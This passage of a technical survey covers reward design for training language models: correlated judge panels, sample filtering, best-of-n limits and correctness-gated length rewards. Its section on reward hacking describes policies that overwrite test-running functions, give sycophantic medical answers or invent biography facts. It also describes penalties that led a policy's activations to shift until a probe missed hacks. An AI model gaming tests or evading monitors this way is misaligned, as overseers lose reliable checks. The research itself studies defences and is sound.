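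Only the differences between a reward model's scores for a prompt affect its preferences, so one model's scores may all happen to be, for example, five points lower than the others'. The minimum score will then nearly always be that model's. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the scores for each pair of responses towards zero.

### How many independent votes a panel contains

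Panels of language-model judges have the same weakness, and researchers have measured it. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\bar\rho$, the *effective number of votes* is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\bar\rho}$$

A panel's effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would be as noisy as the panel's. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

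Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges (five open models with two prompts each). The correlation among three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was 0.56. The next table applies the formula to these three correlations.

| Number of judges | Correlation 0.21 | Correlation 0.39 | Correlation 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
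| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 4.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

In Kohli's study, a majority vote of nine judges was right on 72.0 per cent of items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. The best single judge was right on 71.8 per cent, and on a second dataset it beat the panel by 84.2 per cent to 77.7. All nine judges were wrong together on 5.1 per cent of items, and when they were unanimous they were right only 90.9 per cent of the time. The choice of items could explain part of the gap between 72 and 94 per cent, because a third came from those with the most human disagreement, but correlations between the judges were similar on an easier task with pairs of chatbot responses.

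Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Mixing strong and weak judges worked better by this measure. Adding five open models to six frontier models doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5 per cent of general preference pairs, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three-company panel. On safety pairs, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3 per cent compared with 68.0. More independent votes therefore don't guarantee a better verdict if the extra judges are less accurate.

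Small panels can still improve slightly on their best member. In *JudgeBlender*, Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues (2024) had three small models grade search results on a four-point scale. The best model's agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.245, and a majority vote of the three reached at most 0.262. When they instead combined grades from one model given three prompts, the result depended on how they broke ties. Choosing the lowest tied grade gave 0.202, worse than the best single prompt at 0.237.

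### Panels as training rewards

A panel that grades finished models only has to be right on average, but one that supplies a training reward also determines what the policy learns to do. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) is the clearest test of a voting panel as a reward. Yue and Vance trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and an abstention 0.5. At the default setting, models trained with a typical judge answered every question, so Yue and Vance made each judge stricter until it accepted only 35 per cent of the untrained model's answers.

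The strict judges doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. The 750 training questions included only twelve of this kind that the model answered correctly. The table shows how many new questions of this kind each model refused to answer after training, out of those it could answer correctly before.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
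|---|---|---|
| One strict judge (range over four judges) | 53–82% | 89–98% |
| Majority of five judges, equally strict | 85% | 95% |
| Answer key plus random rejections | 19% | 50% |
| One judge that sees the reference answer | 0% | 0% |
| The model's own earlier votes | 9% | 11% |

The majority vote gave no protection, because it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 per cent of the time. The random rejections made the models abstain about as often, so strictness accounts for only part of the loss.

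One judge with the reference answer did much better than five without it, partly because its default threshold was less strict. When Yue and Vance made its threshold as strict as that of the five judges, it too caused refusals. Still, a judge that knows the answer doesn't need a strict threshold to catch mistakes.

The last row uses votes from the policy itself. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question and treated an answer as correct if at least 20 samples agreed on it. Training on these answers earned almost the same true reward on new questions as training with the answer key, except where the model was badly overconfident.

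Votes from the policy being trained are riskier. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows that under GRPO, a response that agrees with a majority of share $v$ gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-v)/v}$, while a dissenting response gets $-\sqrt{v/(1-v)}$. If seven of eight responses agree, each gets +0.38 and the dissenter gets −2.65, even if the dissenter is right. The paper warns that this drives the policy towards giving one answer every time.

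Panels that score responses on a scale have also had mixed results. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with rubric scores from one or two judges. They also tested a rule that drops a response when two judges' ratings are too far apart. The rule replaces the response's reward with the group mean, which makes its advantage zero. Another variant gives more weight to the judge whose rating is more certain.

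| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by certainty | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

The plain mean did worse than the better of its two judges, and dropping responses on which the judges disagreed improved results for both pairs of judges. But the size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers chose the cutoff using 1,000 prompts from the same benchmark. With whole-number ratings on either a five-point or a ten-point scale, cutoffs of 0.25 and 0.30 should drop the same responses, yet the two runs scored 0.301 and 0.330. That difference is larger than the best ensemble's lead over the best single judge.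 On graduate-level science questions, where they trained five models per method, the ensemble's lead of 0.412 to 0.406 was not statistically significant.

Liu and colleagues also warn that dropping cases where judges disagree could discard a response in which only one judge noticed a safety problem. For safety, a single well-founded objection should probably count as a veto.

*EvoLM* (2026) found no benefit from a panel of five small judges. Policies trained on the panel's rewards averaged 66.2 to 67.7 per cent across benchmarks, depending on how the rewards were combined, while a policy trained with a single judge averaged 69.3 per cent. Together, these experiments give little reason to expect that adding similar judges and averaging their scores will produce a better policy.

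### Why a rule check needs more than one vote

Suppose a verifier makes errors 1 per cent of the time in each direction, and a developer adds two judges with 10 per cent error rates. If all three have one vote each, the judges can outvote the verifier. If their errors are independent, the majority passes 1.2 per cent of bad responses, slightly more than the verifier would pass alone. With the shared blind spot from the earlier example, it passes 5.4 per cent.

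A weighted vote can correct this. For independent voters with error rate $e$ in both directions, the best weight is $\ln((1-e)/e)$, which gives the verifier 4.6 and each judge 2.2. The two judges together have 4.4, so the verifier always decides. Judges with shared errors deserve even less combined weight. (Weights can't fix errors that every voter shares: in Kohli's tests, weighted voting and a more elaborate statistical method recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to correlation.)

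A rule should override the judges only when its verdict is reliable. A program that fails a valid unit test is wrong however highly the judges score it, so a failure should be final. A pass only shows that the program works on the cases tested, so a judge may still be right to reject it.

Matching an answer against a list of accepted wordings has the opposite pattern. A match is strong evidence that the answer is right, but a mismatch may only mean that the wording differs. On one of Yue and Vance's datasets, the answer key rejected 37 to 39 per cent of right answers. Llama trained on that key abstained on 70 per cent of new questions and ended with a slightly lower true reward than before training. Training with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, without the key, produced a better model.

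For such a check, the developer can accept every match and send only the mismatches to a judge. If the key wrongly rejects 38 per cent of right answers and the judge wrongly rejects 10 per cent of those, the combined false reject rate is 3.8 per cent. However, the judge may also accept wrong answers that the key rejected, so a developer should first measure both kinds of error on labelled examples. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small trusted set to choose the voting rule. When they did this on eight factuality datasets, their method chose a plain majority every time.

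Some training systems already keep rules outside the vote. In *JURY-RL*, a vote among the policy's samples selects a candidate answer, which is accepted only if it passes a formal proof check. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) has several judges rank a group of responses and combines their weighted rankings, so the judges don't need a common scale. If every response breaks a fixed rule, the system skips both the ranking and the update, so the policy never learns from the least bad of several failures.

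### Judge calls per sample

A panel of $K$ judges needs $K$ calls per response, or $K \times C$ if each judge checks $C$ criteria separately. Three judges checking ten rubric items separately need 30 calls per response. Yue and Vance's runs had 120 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight responses per question, so one judge would need up to 30,720 calls and five would need up to 153,600.

Developers can skip some judge calls without changing the verdict. For a majority of three, the third judge matters only when the first two disagree. With independent 10 per cent error rates, that happens 18 per cent of the time, so the average is 2.18 calls. Under unanimity, the system can stop at the first failure, which averages 1.11 calls for a bad response and 2.71 for a good one. Starting with a check that needs little compute and can settle the verdict alone, such as a unit test, saves more because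 a failure makes every judge call unnecessary.

Other methods build the panel into one model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three separate reward models with a single one that has three scoring heads. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on about 8,500 written discussions among several stronger models. It scored 74.5 per cent on JudgeBench, a test of judging accuracy, compared with 67.1 per cent for the best of the 70-billion-parameter models they tested. It needs one call per verdict, but the call is longer because the judge writes out a discussion. They tested it as an evaluator, so it is unknown how well it would work when a policy is trained against it.

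Extra judge calls bring diminishing returns. In Kohli's panel, going from five judges to nine raised the number of calls by 80 per cent but added only 0.22 effective votes.

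## Discarding samples that fail any check

Once a check or a vote has rejected a response, the developer still has to decide what to do with it. Most of the schemes so far give it a low reward. A filter throws it away, and the policy learns only from responses that passed every check. A typical pipeline has four steps:

1. The policy writes many responses to each prompt.
2. Every check examines every response, and the system drops any response that fails one of them.
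3. A reward model ranks the survivors.
4. The system keeps the best one or two survivors for each prompt.

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the policy then trains to imitate the remaining responses, as in the CRRAFT version of Meta's CGPO. Best-of-n involves no training, and the user receives the top-ranked remaining response. Lambert notes that published work documents few practical details, such as which prompts to use and how to choose the reward model.

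### What the policy doesn't learn from failures

A reward of zero makes a failed response less likely in a GRPO group with some successes, while a discarded response has no effect on the update. Discarded failures become rarer only because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so raising the probability of one response lowers the probability of the rest, including good answers that the policy didn't happen to sample.

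Discarding failed samples has a small effect on average accuracy. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on maths problems, with four samples per prompt. RAFT repeats rejection-sampling fine-tuning, sampling from the updated policy each time. RAFT++ also corrects for samples that come from a slightly older policy and limits how far one update can move the policy. Reinforce is a policy-gradient method, used here with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

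| Method | Treatment of wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | Discards them | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | Discards them | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | Always makes them less likely | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | Makes them less likely if the group has a right answer | 56.3% | 28.4% |

GRPO beat RAFT++ by less than a point on both models. Reinforce did worse than RAFT++, and Xiong and colleagues traced much of the shortfall to prompts where every answer was wrong. GRPO gets no training signal from those prompts because all the advantages are zero. So training the policy against wrong answers seems to help mainly when there is a correct one to compare them with.

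The filter's main disadvantage was in later training. Models trained with it learned faster than those trained with GRPO for the first 100 to 200 steps, but then fell behind. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a rapid fall in *entropy*, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next words. A policy with low entropy keeps writing similar solutions and finds fewer new ones.

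Experiments that train on only right or only wrong answers support this explanation. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that penalizing wrong answers, without rewarding right ones, improved results for both single and repeated attempts and often matched PPO and GRPO. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that training on right answers alone cut entropy quickly, while training on wrong answers alone kept it higher. But it also reports that using either kind alone harmed reasoning, and that negative-only training benefited only certain models.

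### How many samples survive

Survival rates multiply. If a policy passes each of five checks 80 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, the share of responses that pass all five is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

With four samples per prompt, about 20 per cent of prompts then have no surviving response. On a harder prompt, where the policy passes each check half the time, only 3 per cent of responses survive, and even with eight samples there is a 78 per cent chance that all are discarded.

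If five checks each reject a fifth of the responses, the share that passes all five can range from 80 per cent, when they all reject the same responses, to zero, when each rejects a different fifth. A developer therefore needs to measure how often responses pass all the checks, because the separate pass rates don't determine this.

*Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains agents for weather reporting, describes a filter with several checks. An attempt survives only if it

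- earns full marks from the verifier,
- calls the tool that the question requires,
- suffers no infrastructure failure,
- ends with a valid answer containing finite numbers, and
- runs code or gives an answer in every turn.

The first two conditions alone left 31.7 per cent of attempts by a 4-billion-parameter model and 55.0 per cent of those by a 27-billion-parameter one. The pipeline then keeps at most two attempts per question from each model, ranked by fewest execution errors, then fewest turns, then shortest response. The ranking uses no reward model, which avoids one source of error. An attempt in which the agent repaired its own faulty code can survive, but it ranks below attempts that needed no repair, so the policy may be trained on few examples of recovery.

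*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) trains a model to write test inputs that tell two candidate programs apart. The pipeline keeps an attempt only if the input is valid and the two programs respond to it differently. The input must be valid because a difference on an input that the problem doesn't allow would prove nothing. About 60,000 attempts by a 235-billion-parameter teacher passed both checks and were used to train a 30-billion-parameter model.

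### How many survivors are wrong

Even a fairly accurate check can leave many wrong answers when right ones are rare. Suppose 5 per cent of samples are correct, and the check accepts 95 per cent of correct samples and 2 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples, 47.5 correct and 19 wrong ones survive on average, so about 29 per cent of the survivors are wrong. In general, with a share $p$ of correct samples, a true accept rate $\tau$ and a false accept rate $f$, the correct share of the survivors is

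$$\frac{p\,\tau}{p\,\tau + (1-p)f}$$

The next table applies the same check to prompts of different difficulty.

| Samples that are correct | Correct survivors per 1,000 | Wrong survivors per 1,000 | Share of survivors that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 10 | 2% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 19 | 29% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |

Drawing more samples doesn't change these shares. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that best-of-n returns a correct answer if it picks at random among the accepted ones:

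$$S_n = \frac{p\,\tau}{s}\,\bigl(1 - (1-s)^n\bigr), \qquad s = p\,\tau + (1-p)f$$

Here $s$ is the chance that the check accepts a sample. The bracket is the chance that at least one sample survives, and the fraction in front is the correct share of the survivors. With the numbers from the first example:

| Samples | At least one is correct | The returned answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
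| 8 | 34% | 30% |
| 64 | 96% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 71% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made the general argument earlier and pointed out that developers also build training data this way. They found that when a wrong answer is penalised, the best number of attempts is often below ten. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading of maths solutions with manual grading. The gap persisted however many samples the system drew, and false accepts were more common on harder benchmarks.

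A second check with the same error rates and independent errors would cut the 19 wrong survivors to about 0.4 and the wrong share to under 1 per cent. But checks can share errors, as panels of judges do. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. ("How pass/fail checks are gamed" explains where false accepts come from.)

The quality of the check also affects the trained model. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on sets of 5,000 sampled programs. Training on programs that passed a carefully built set of tests slightly lowered the model's success rate with one attempt but clearly raised it with five or ten. Training on randomly chosen programs lowered the one-attempt rate further and raised the ten-attempt rate only slightly.

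### Hard prompts disappear

The table of survivors also shows how easy prompts dominate the training data. With 1,000 samples each, the easiest of the three prompts contributes 485 survivors and the hardest 29. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) identifies this bias in any scheme that draws the same number of samples for every prompt. A cap such as Zephyrus-R1's limit of two per question evens out the contributions of prompts that have survivors, but prompts with none are still missing from the data.

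Discarding failed samples can leave many prompts with few or no samples. In Iyengar's sample of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem on 27 per cent of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96 per cent of them. Ten attempts actually solve 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

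Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, collected 1,833 programming problems that Qwen3-4B solved at most twice in 64 attempts. Four new samples per problem produced a correct program for only 42 problems, so a filter that keeps only correct programs would discard nearly all the samples.

One remedy is to draw more samples for problems the policy fails to solve. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an example schedule that draws two samples for every problem, ten more for those still unsolved, and another 100 for any that remain. A problem that the policy solves 5 per cent of the time has a 10 per cent chance of a correct sample after the first round, 46 per cent after the second and 99.7 per cent after the third.

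However, a longer search also lets through more wrong solutions. If the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the check has the error rates used above, about 21 wrong solutions pass for every correct one. Extra sampling on the hardest problems is therefore safe only with a very strict check.

Losing the hardest prompts may not always be harmful. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) removed the hardest quarter of prompts from DPO training, and two models improved slightly on a chat benchmark. A reward model chose the better and worse response in each training pair, and its scores may be least reliable on hard prompts. The result is weaker evidence about maths or code, where the policy can learn something new from a rare correct solution.

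### Less variety, and a return of reward-model errors

A filter can also remove good but unusual solutions. Suppose 90 per cent of a policy's correct solutions to a problem use method A and 10 per cent use method B. If four solutions remain after filtering, there is a 66 per cent chance that none uses B. If the pipeline then keeps only the highest-scoring solution and the reward model always scores A above B, B gets into the training data only when all four solutions use it, which happens once in 10,000 times.

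Gurung and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the sampling. They had Qwen3-4B propose several distinct approaches to each problem, as either a plain list or a tree of decisions, and then write a solution from each. After training, they measured pass@64 (the share of problems with at least one correct program in 64 attempts) on hard problems from two other benchmarks.

| Training data | pass@64 |
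|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 5.2% |
| Correct solutions from 4 ordinary samples | 5.2% |
| Correct solutions from 64 ordinary samples | 6.5% |
| Correct solutions from 4 approaches, tree | 15.5% |
| Correct solutions from 4 approaches, list | 17.5% |
| Wrong solutions from 4 approaches, tree | 12.8% |
| Wrong solutions from 4 approaches, list | 14.8% |

Keeping only the correct solutions from ordinary samples barely changed how many problems the model could solve, even with 64 samples per problem. Training on varied solutions roughly tripled that number, and even varied wrong solutions did better than ordinary correct ones. That last comparison isn't quite fair, because almost every sample on these problems fails, so the sets of wrong solutions were presumably much larger. Still, keeping only correct solutions added 2.7 points to both kinds of varied data, far less than the variety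 itself added.

The ranking step can bring back the reward model's errors. In the first example, a random survivor is wrong 29 per cent of the time. Suppose the reward model gives its highest scores to ten polished survivors, six of them wrong. With enough samples, best-of-n nearly always returns one of these, so it is wrong 60 per cent of the time. If only one of the ten were wrong, ranking would reduce the error rate to 10 per cent. Iyengar proves that, in general, accuracy approaches the correct share among the highest-scoring responses as n grows.

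Whether ranking helps therefore depends on how accurate the verifier is among the highest-scored samples, and average accuracy can hide errors there. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, a verifier scored a correct attempt above a wrong one 79 per cent of the time across all tasks, but only 75 per cent within the same task. Attempts at easy tasks had higher scores overall, so the first figure overstated how well the verifier could choose between attempts at the same task.

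If the checks test only correctness, fine-tuning on the top-ranked passing samples can still teach the policy to write the longer answers and lists that reward models often favour.

### Dropping flagged samples compared with penalizing them

Developers can also filter during reinforcement learning, using a detector to flag responses that look like reward hacking. They then either drop the flagged responses from the group or subtract a penalty from their reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) tested penalties for detected hacks in a coding task and a medical conversation task, along with *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model to use a loophole during training and removes the instruction afterwards. The best methods performed about as well as training without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking, though results varied between runs.

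Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared dropping with penalties directly. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in three environments, using ten random seeds per method:

- In **coding**, a program earns 3.0 for passing its tests and 0.5 for compiling, but it can replace the function that runs the tests.
- In **medical chat**, an answer that agrees with a physician earns 1.0, and a wrong answer that agrees with the patient's own suggestion earns 0.5.
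- In **biography writing**, the reward counts detail twice as heavily as accuracy, so invented facts can pay.

One detector was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. The other was a judge, Qwen3 235B. The table shows their accuracy on test sets before training. The lower thresholds are from an improved design described below.

| Environment | Detector | Accuracy | Hacks caught | Other responses wrongly flagged |
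|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Probe | 76% | 51% | 10% |
| Coding | Judge | 86% | 67% | 4% |
| Medical chat | Probe | 62% | 18% | 10% |
| Medical chat | Probe, lower threshold | 61% | 75% | 48% |
| Medical chat | Judge | 65% | 14% | 3% |
| Biography | Probe | 69% | 62% | 27% |
| Biography | Probe, lower threshold | 68% | 68% | 32% |
| Biography | Judge | 58% | 29% | 25% |

In coding, every run without a detector learned to hack, and so did most runs with a standard penalty from either detector. Simulated detectors that made random errors did as well or better, even at 70 per cent accuracy, because their mistakes had no pattern for the policy to learn.

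A penalty can work with an imperfect detector because it lowers the average reward for hacking. Wong and colleagues calculate that, with a penalty of 3.0 and a detector that is wrong at random 10 per cent of the time, a hack earns 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. When training discards flagged responses instead, a missed hack still earns the full 3.5.

To see the difference, suppose a GRPO group of 16 responses has ten hacks, two correct solutions and four incorrect ones that compile, and the detector misses one hack. The table shows the total advantage for each type of response.

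| Treatment of the nine flagged hacks | All hacks | Right solutions | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 3.0 | −2.24 | +4.16 | −1.92 |
| Dropped | +1.15 | +2.31 | −3.46 |

Penalizing flagged hacks makes hacking less common overall. If training discards them instead, the only remaining hack is the one the check missed, and the update reinforces it as strongly as a correct solution.

Discarding flagged samples can fail even with perfect labels. When Wong and colleagues removed every hack from the coding runs, the model still learned to hack in four of the ten. They counted a program as a hack only if it replaced the tests and didn't solve the problem, so programs that replaced the tests and also solved the problem stayed in the group with full reward. This taught the model to replace the tests, and nothing in the training discouraged the hacks themselves because the filter had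 removed them.

Penalties have a different weakness in that they also teach the policy about the detector. When the probe set the penalties, the policy's internal activations shifted until the probe detected fewer hacks. Dropping samples caused no such shift, although some runs still hacked in ways the probe had missed from the start. With the judge, dropping samples brought no benefit. Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking, but the strongest setting, a graded penalty at double weight, made 40 per cent of runs collapse into useless answers.

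Wong and colleagues therefore recommend dropping flagged responses when the detector is a probe. In the other two environments, they combined dropping with a lower threshold and easier problems. When the detector was a judge, they kept the penalty but used a stronger judge, a lower threshold and easier problems.

| Environment | Method | Change in hacking rate, compared with no detector |
|---|---|---|
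| Medical chat | Probe, dropping | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge, penalty | −23.2 points |
| Biography | Probe, dropping | −9 points |
| Biography | Judge, penalty | −86.2 points |

Both methods reduced hacking in medical chat to the level seen in training without the loophole, with little or no loss of accuracy. The probe worked even though it wrongly flagged almost half of the responses that weren't hacks. Dropping those responses wastes samples, but penalising them would have discouraged good answers. In biography writing, the probe caught only about 30 per cent of the hacks that emerged in training, and dropping did slightly worse than a penalty would have. Several settings changed at once, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of dropping.

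Filtering worked better at an earlier stage in *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking. Hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning when hacks were removed from the examples the model had imitated beforehand. Penalties during reinforcement learning also preserved performance on the real task and held hacking below 20 per cent, but they need a detector throughout training, while the filter needs labels only once. Such a filter can't remove a hack that the policy first discovers during reinforcement learning, which is how hacking arose in Wong and colleagues' coding runs.

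## Length and efficiency rewards paid only for correct answers

Developers often use a gate to make reasoning models write less. A *reasoning model* works through a problem in text, often over thousands of tokens, before it answers. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that models such as DeepSeek-R1 use about 1,000 tokens to add 2 and 3, while ordinary chat models use about 10. Long reasoning keeps users waiting and takes computation, which grows faster than the length because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Training on correctness alone gives the model little reason to stop early, since a right answer earns the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000.

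### Why brevity needs a condition

If every short response earns a reward, a wrong answer can make up for being wrong by being short. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a toy task in which a model multiplies a sequence of numbers and loses reward for every token, whether or not its answer is correct. The penalty made a model both accurate and brief when it could already write correct answers of moderate length, but the same penalty made training fail on an earlier checkpoint. An unconditional penalty may therefore be safe if the policy already produces some short correct answers, but that is rarely true of every prompt in a training set.

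*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compares a length reward for all answers with one for correct answers only. The correct-only reward gave higher accuracy, as expected, but it also gave shorter responses. The paper's explanation is that rewarding all answers for length weakens the pressure to shorten right ones, because short wrong answers and long right answers can then earn similar rewards.

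### What a wrong answer earns

Moonshot AI used an early length penalty to train its 2025 model Kimi k1.5. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) adapts this penalty by restricting it to correct answers and centring it on zero. It also reverses the penalty on harder questions, where few responses in the group are right, so that longer correct answers earn more.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, multiply the whole reward by correctness:

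$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] \left(1 - \alpha \, \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell - \mu}{s}\right)\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the response's length, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct responses to the same prompt, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.90, one a standard deviation shorter gets 0.95, and one a standard deviation longer gets 0.85.

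The conditioned reward that Liu and colleagues tested in *GDPO* uses a fixed length limit instead. A correct answer earns 1, plus a length reward of 1 if it has at most 4,000 tokens.

| Reward | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | Correctness reward, adjusted for length | Also adjusted for length |
| *Learning When to Stop* | Correctness reward, adjusted for length | No adjustment for length |
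| Arora and Zanette | Between 1 − α and 1 | 0 |
| GDPO, conditioned | 2 within the limit, 1 over it | 0 |

The last two rewards differ in whether they keep favoring shorter answers. Under the fixed limit, a correct answer of 3,900 tokens earns as much as one of 400. The next section covers how policies behave near such a limit. Arora and Zanette's formula compares each answer's length with the current average for its prompt, so a hard problem that needs 6,000 tokens isn't penalized more than an easy one that needs 300. But the average falls as the policy improves, and shorter answers continue to earn more however short they become.

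As long as $\alpha$ is below 1, any correct answer earns more than any wrong one. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tests values up to 1.0, at which a very long correct answer earns almost nothing. Arora and Zanette trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for 100 steps. Its token use fell by about half on school maths with similar accuracy, by 30 per cent on the MATH benchmark with a 1 per cent loss in accuracy, and by 16 per cent on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition, where accuracy rose slightly.

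### What GDPO changes

Ordinary GRPO normalizes the total of the rewards, which merges different outcomes, as the first section showed. GDPO, from Nvidia, normalizes each reward separately:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{r_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}$$

In a group of two responses with total rewards of 0 and 2, the advantages are −1.41 and +1.41 instead of GRPO's −0.71 and +0.71. A second normalization across the whole batch stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Without it, some runs failed to converge.

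The four responses from the first section show what this does to compensation. The length reward here is unconditioned.

| Response | Add, then normalize (GRPO) | Normalize, then add (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|
| A: right, long | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| B and C: wrong, short | +0.58 each | +0.42 each |
| D: wrong, long | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GDPO ranks the right answer first because only one response earned the correctness reward, and normalization makes a rare success count for more. But it still reinforces the short wrong answers. When two responses are right but long and the third is wrong but short, their total rewards are equal, and GDPO with equal weights doesn't distinguish them because each response's correctness and length advantages cancel. Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO does distinguish responses with equal totals.

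In a tool-use test averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8 per cent accuracy when trained with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO. Its rate of correct formatting was 80.7 per cent with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation resulted in 29.3 per cent accuracy and no correct formatting.

### The test on a 7B model

Liu and colleagues then trained the distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition maths for 500 steps, with and without the condition on the length reward. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and varied the length weight. "Over length" is the percentage of responses longer than 4,000 tokens, and the average covers five maths benchmarks, including AIME.

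| Training | Length weight | AIME accuracy | AIME over length | Average accuracy | Average over length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.4 | 85.6 | 68.0 | 54.2 |
| GRPO, unconditioned | 1 | 50.2 | 2.1 | 68.3 | 0.9 |
| | 0.5 | 52.1 | 2.3 | 68.7 | 0.9 |
| | 0.25 | 53.3 | 4.9 | 68.8 | 2.1 |
| GRPO, conditioned | 1 | 53.3 | 29.2 | 68.3 | 10.7 |
| | 0.25 | 56.8 | 51.2 | 70.6 | 20.2 |
| GDPO, unconditioned | 1 | 53.1 | 0.2 | 68.8 | 0.2 |
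| | 0.5 | 53.8 | 0.8 | 68.6 | 0.5 |
| | 0.25 | 54.7 | 3.9 | 69.3 | 1.6 |
| GDPO, conditioned | 1 | 57.7 | 12.3 | 70.4 | 4.9 |
| | 0.25 | 57.7 | 32.8 | 71.2 | 13.8 |

Without the condition, cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses ran over the limit. On AIME, the rate stayed between 2.1 and 2.5 per cent under GRPO and between 0.2 and 1.5 per cent under GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 noticeably loosened the constraint. Liu and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since brevity is so much easier to learn than competition maths that the policy learns it first at almost any weight. In their runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell.

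Giving the length reward only for correct answers raised AIME accuracy from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent under GRPO and from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent under GDPO. But the share of over-length answers also rose, from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent under GRPO and from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent under GDPO. At equal weights, only GDPO with this correctness condition beat the untrained model on AIME.

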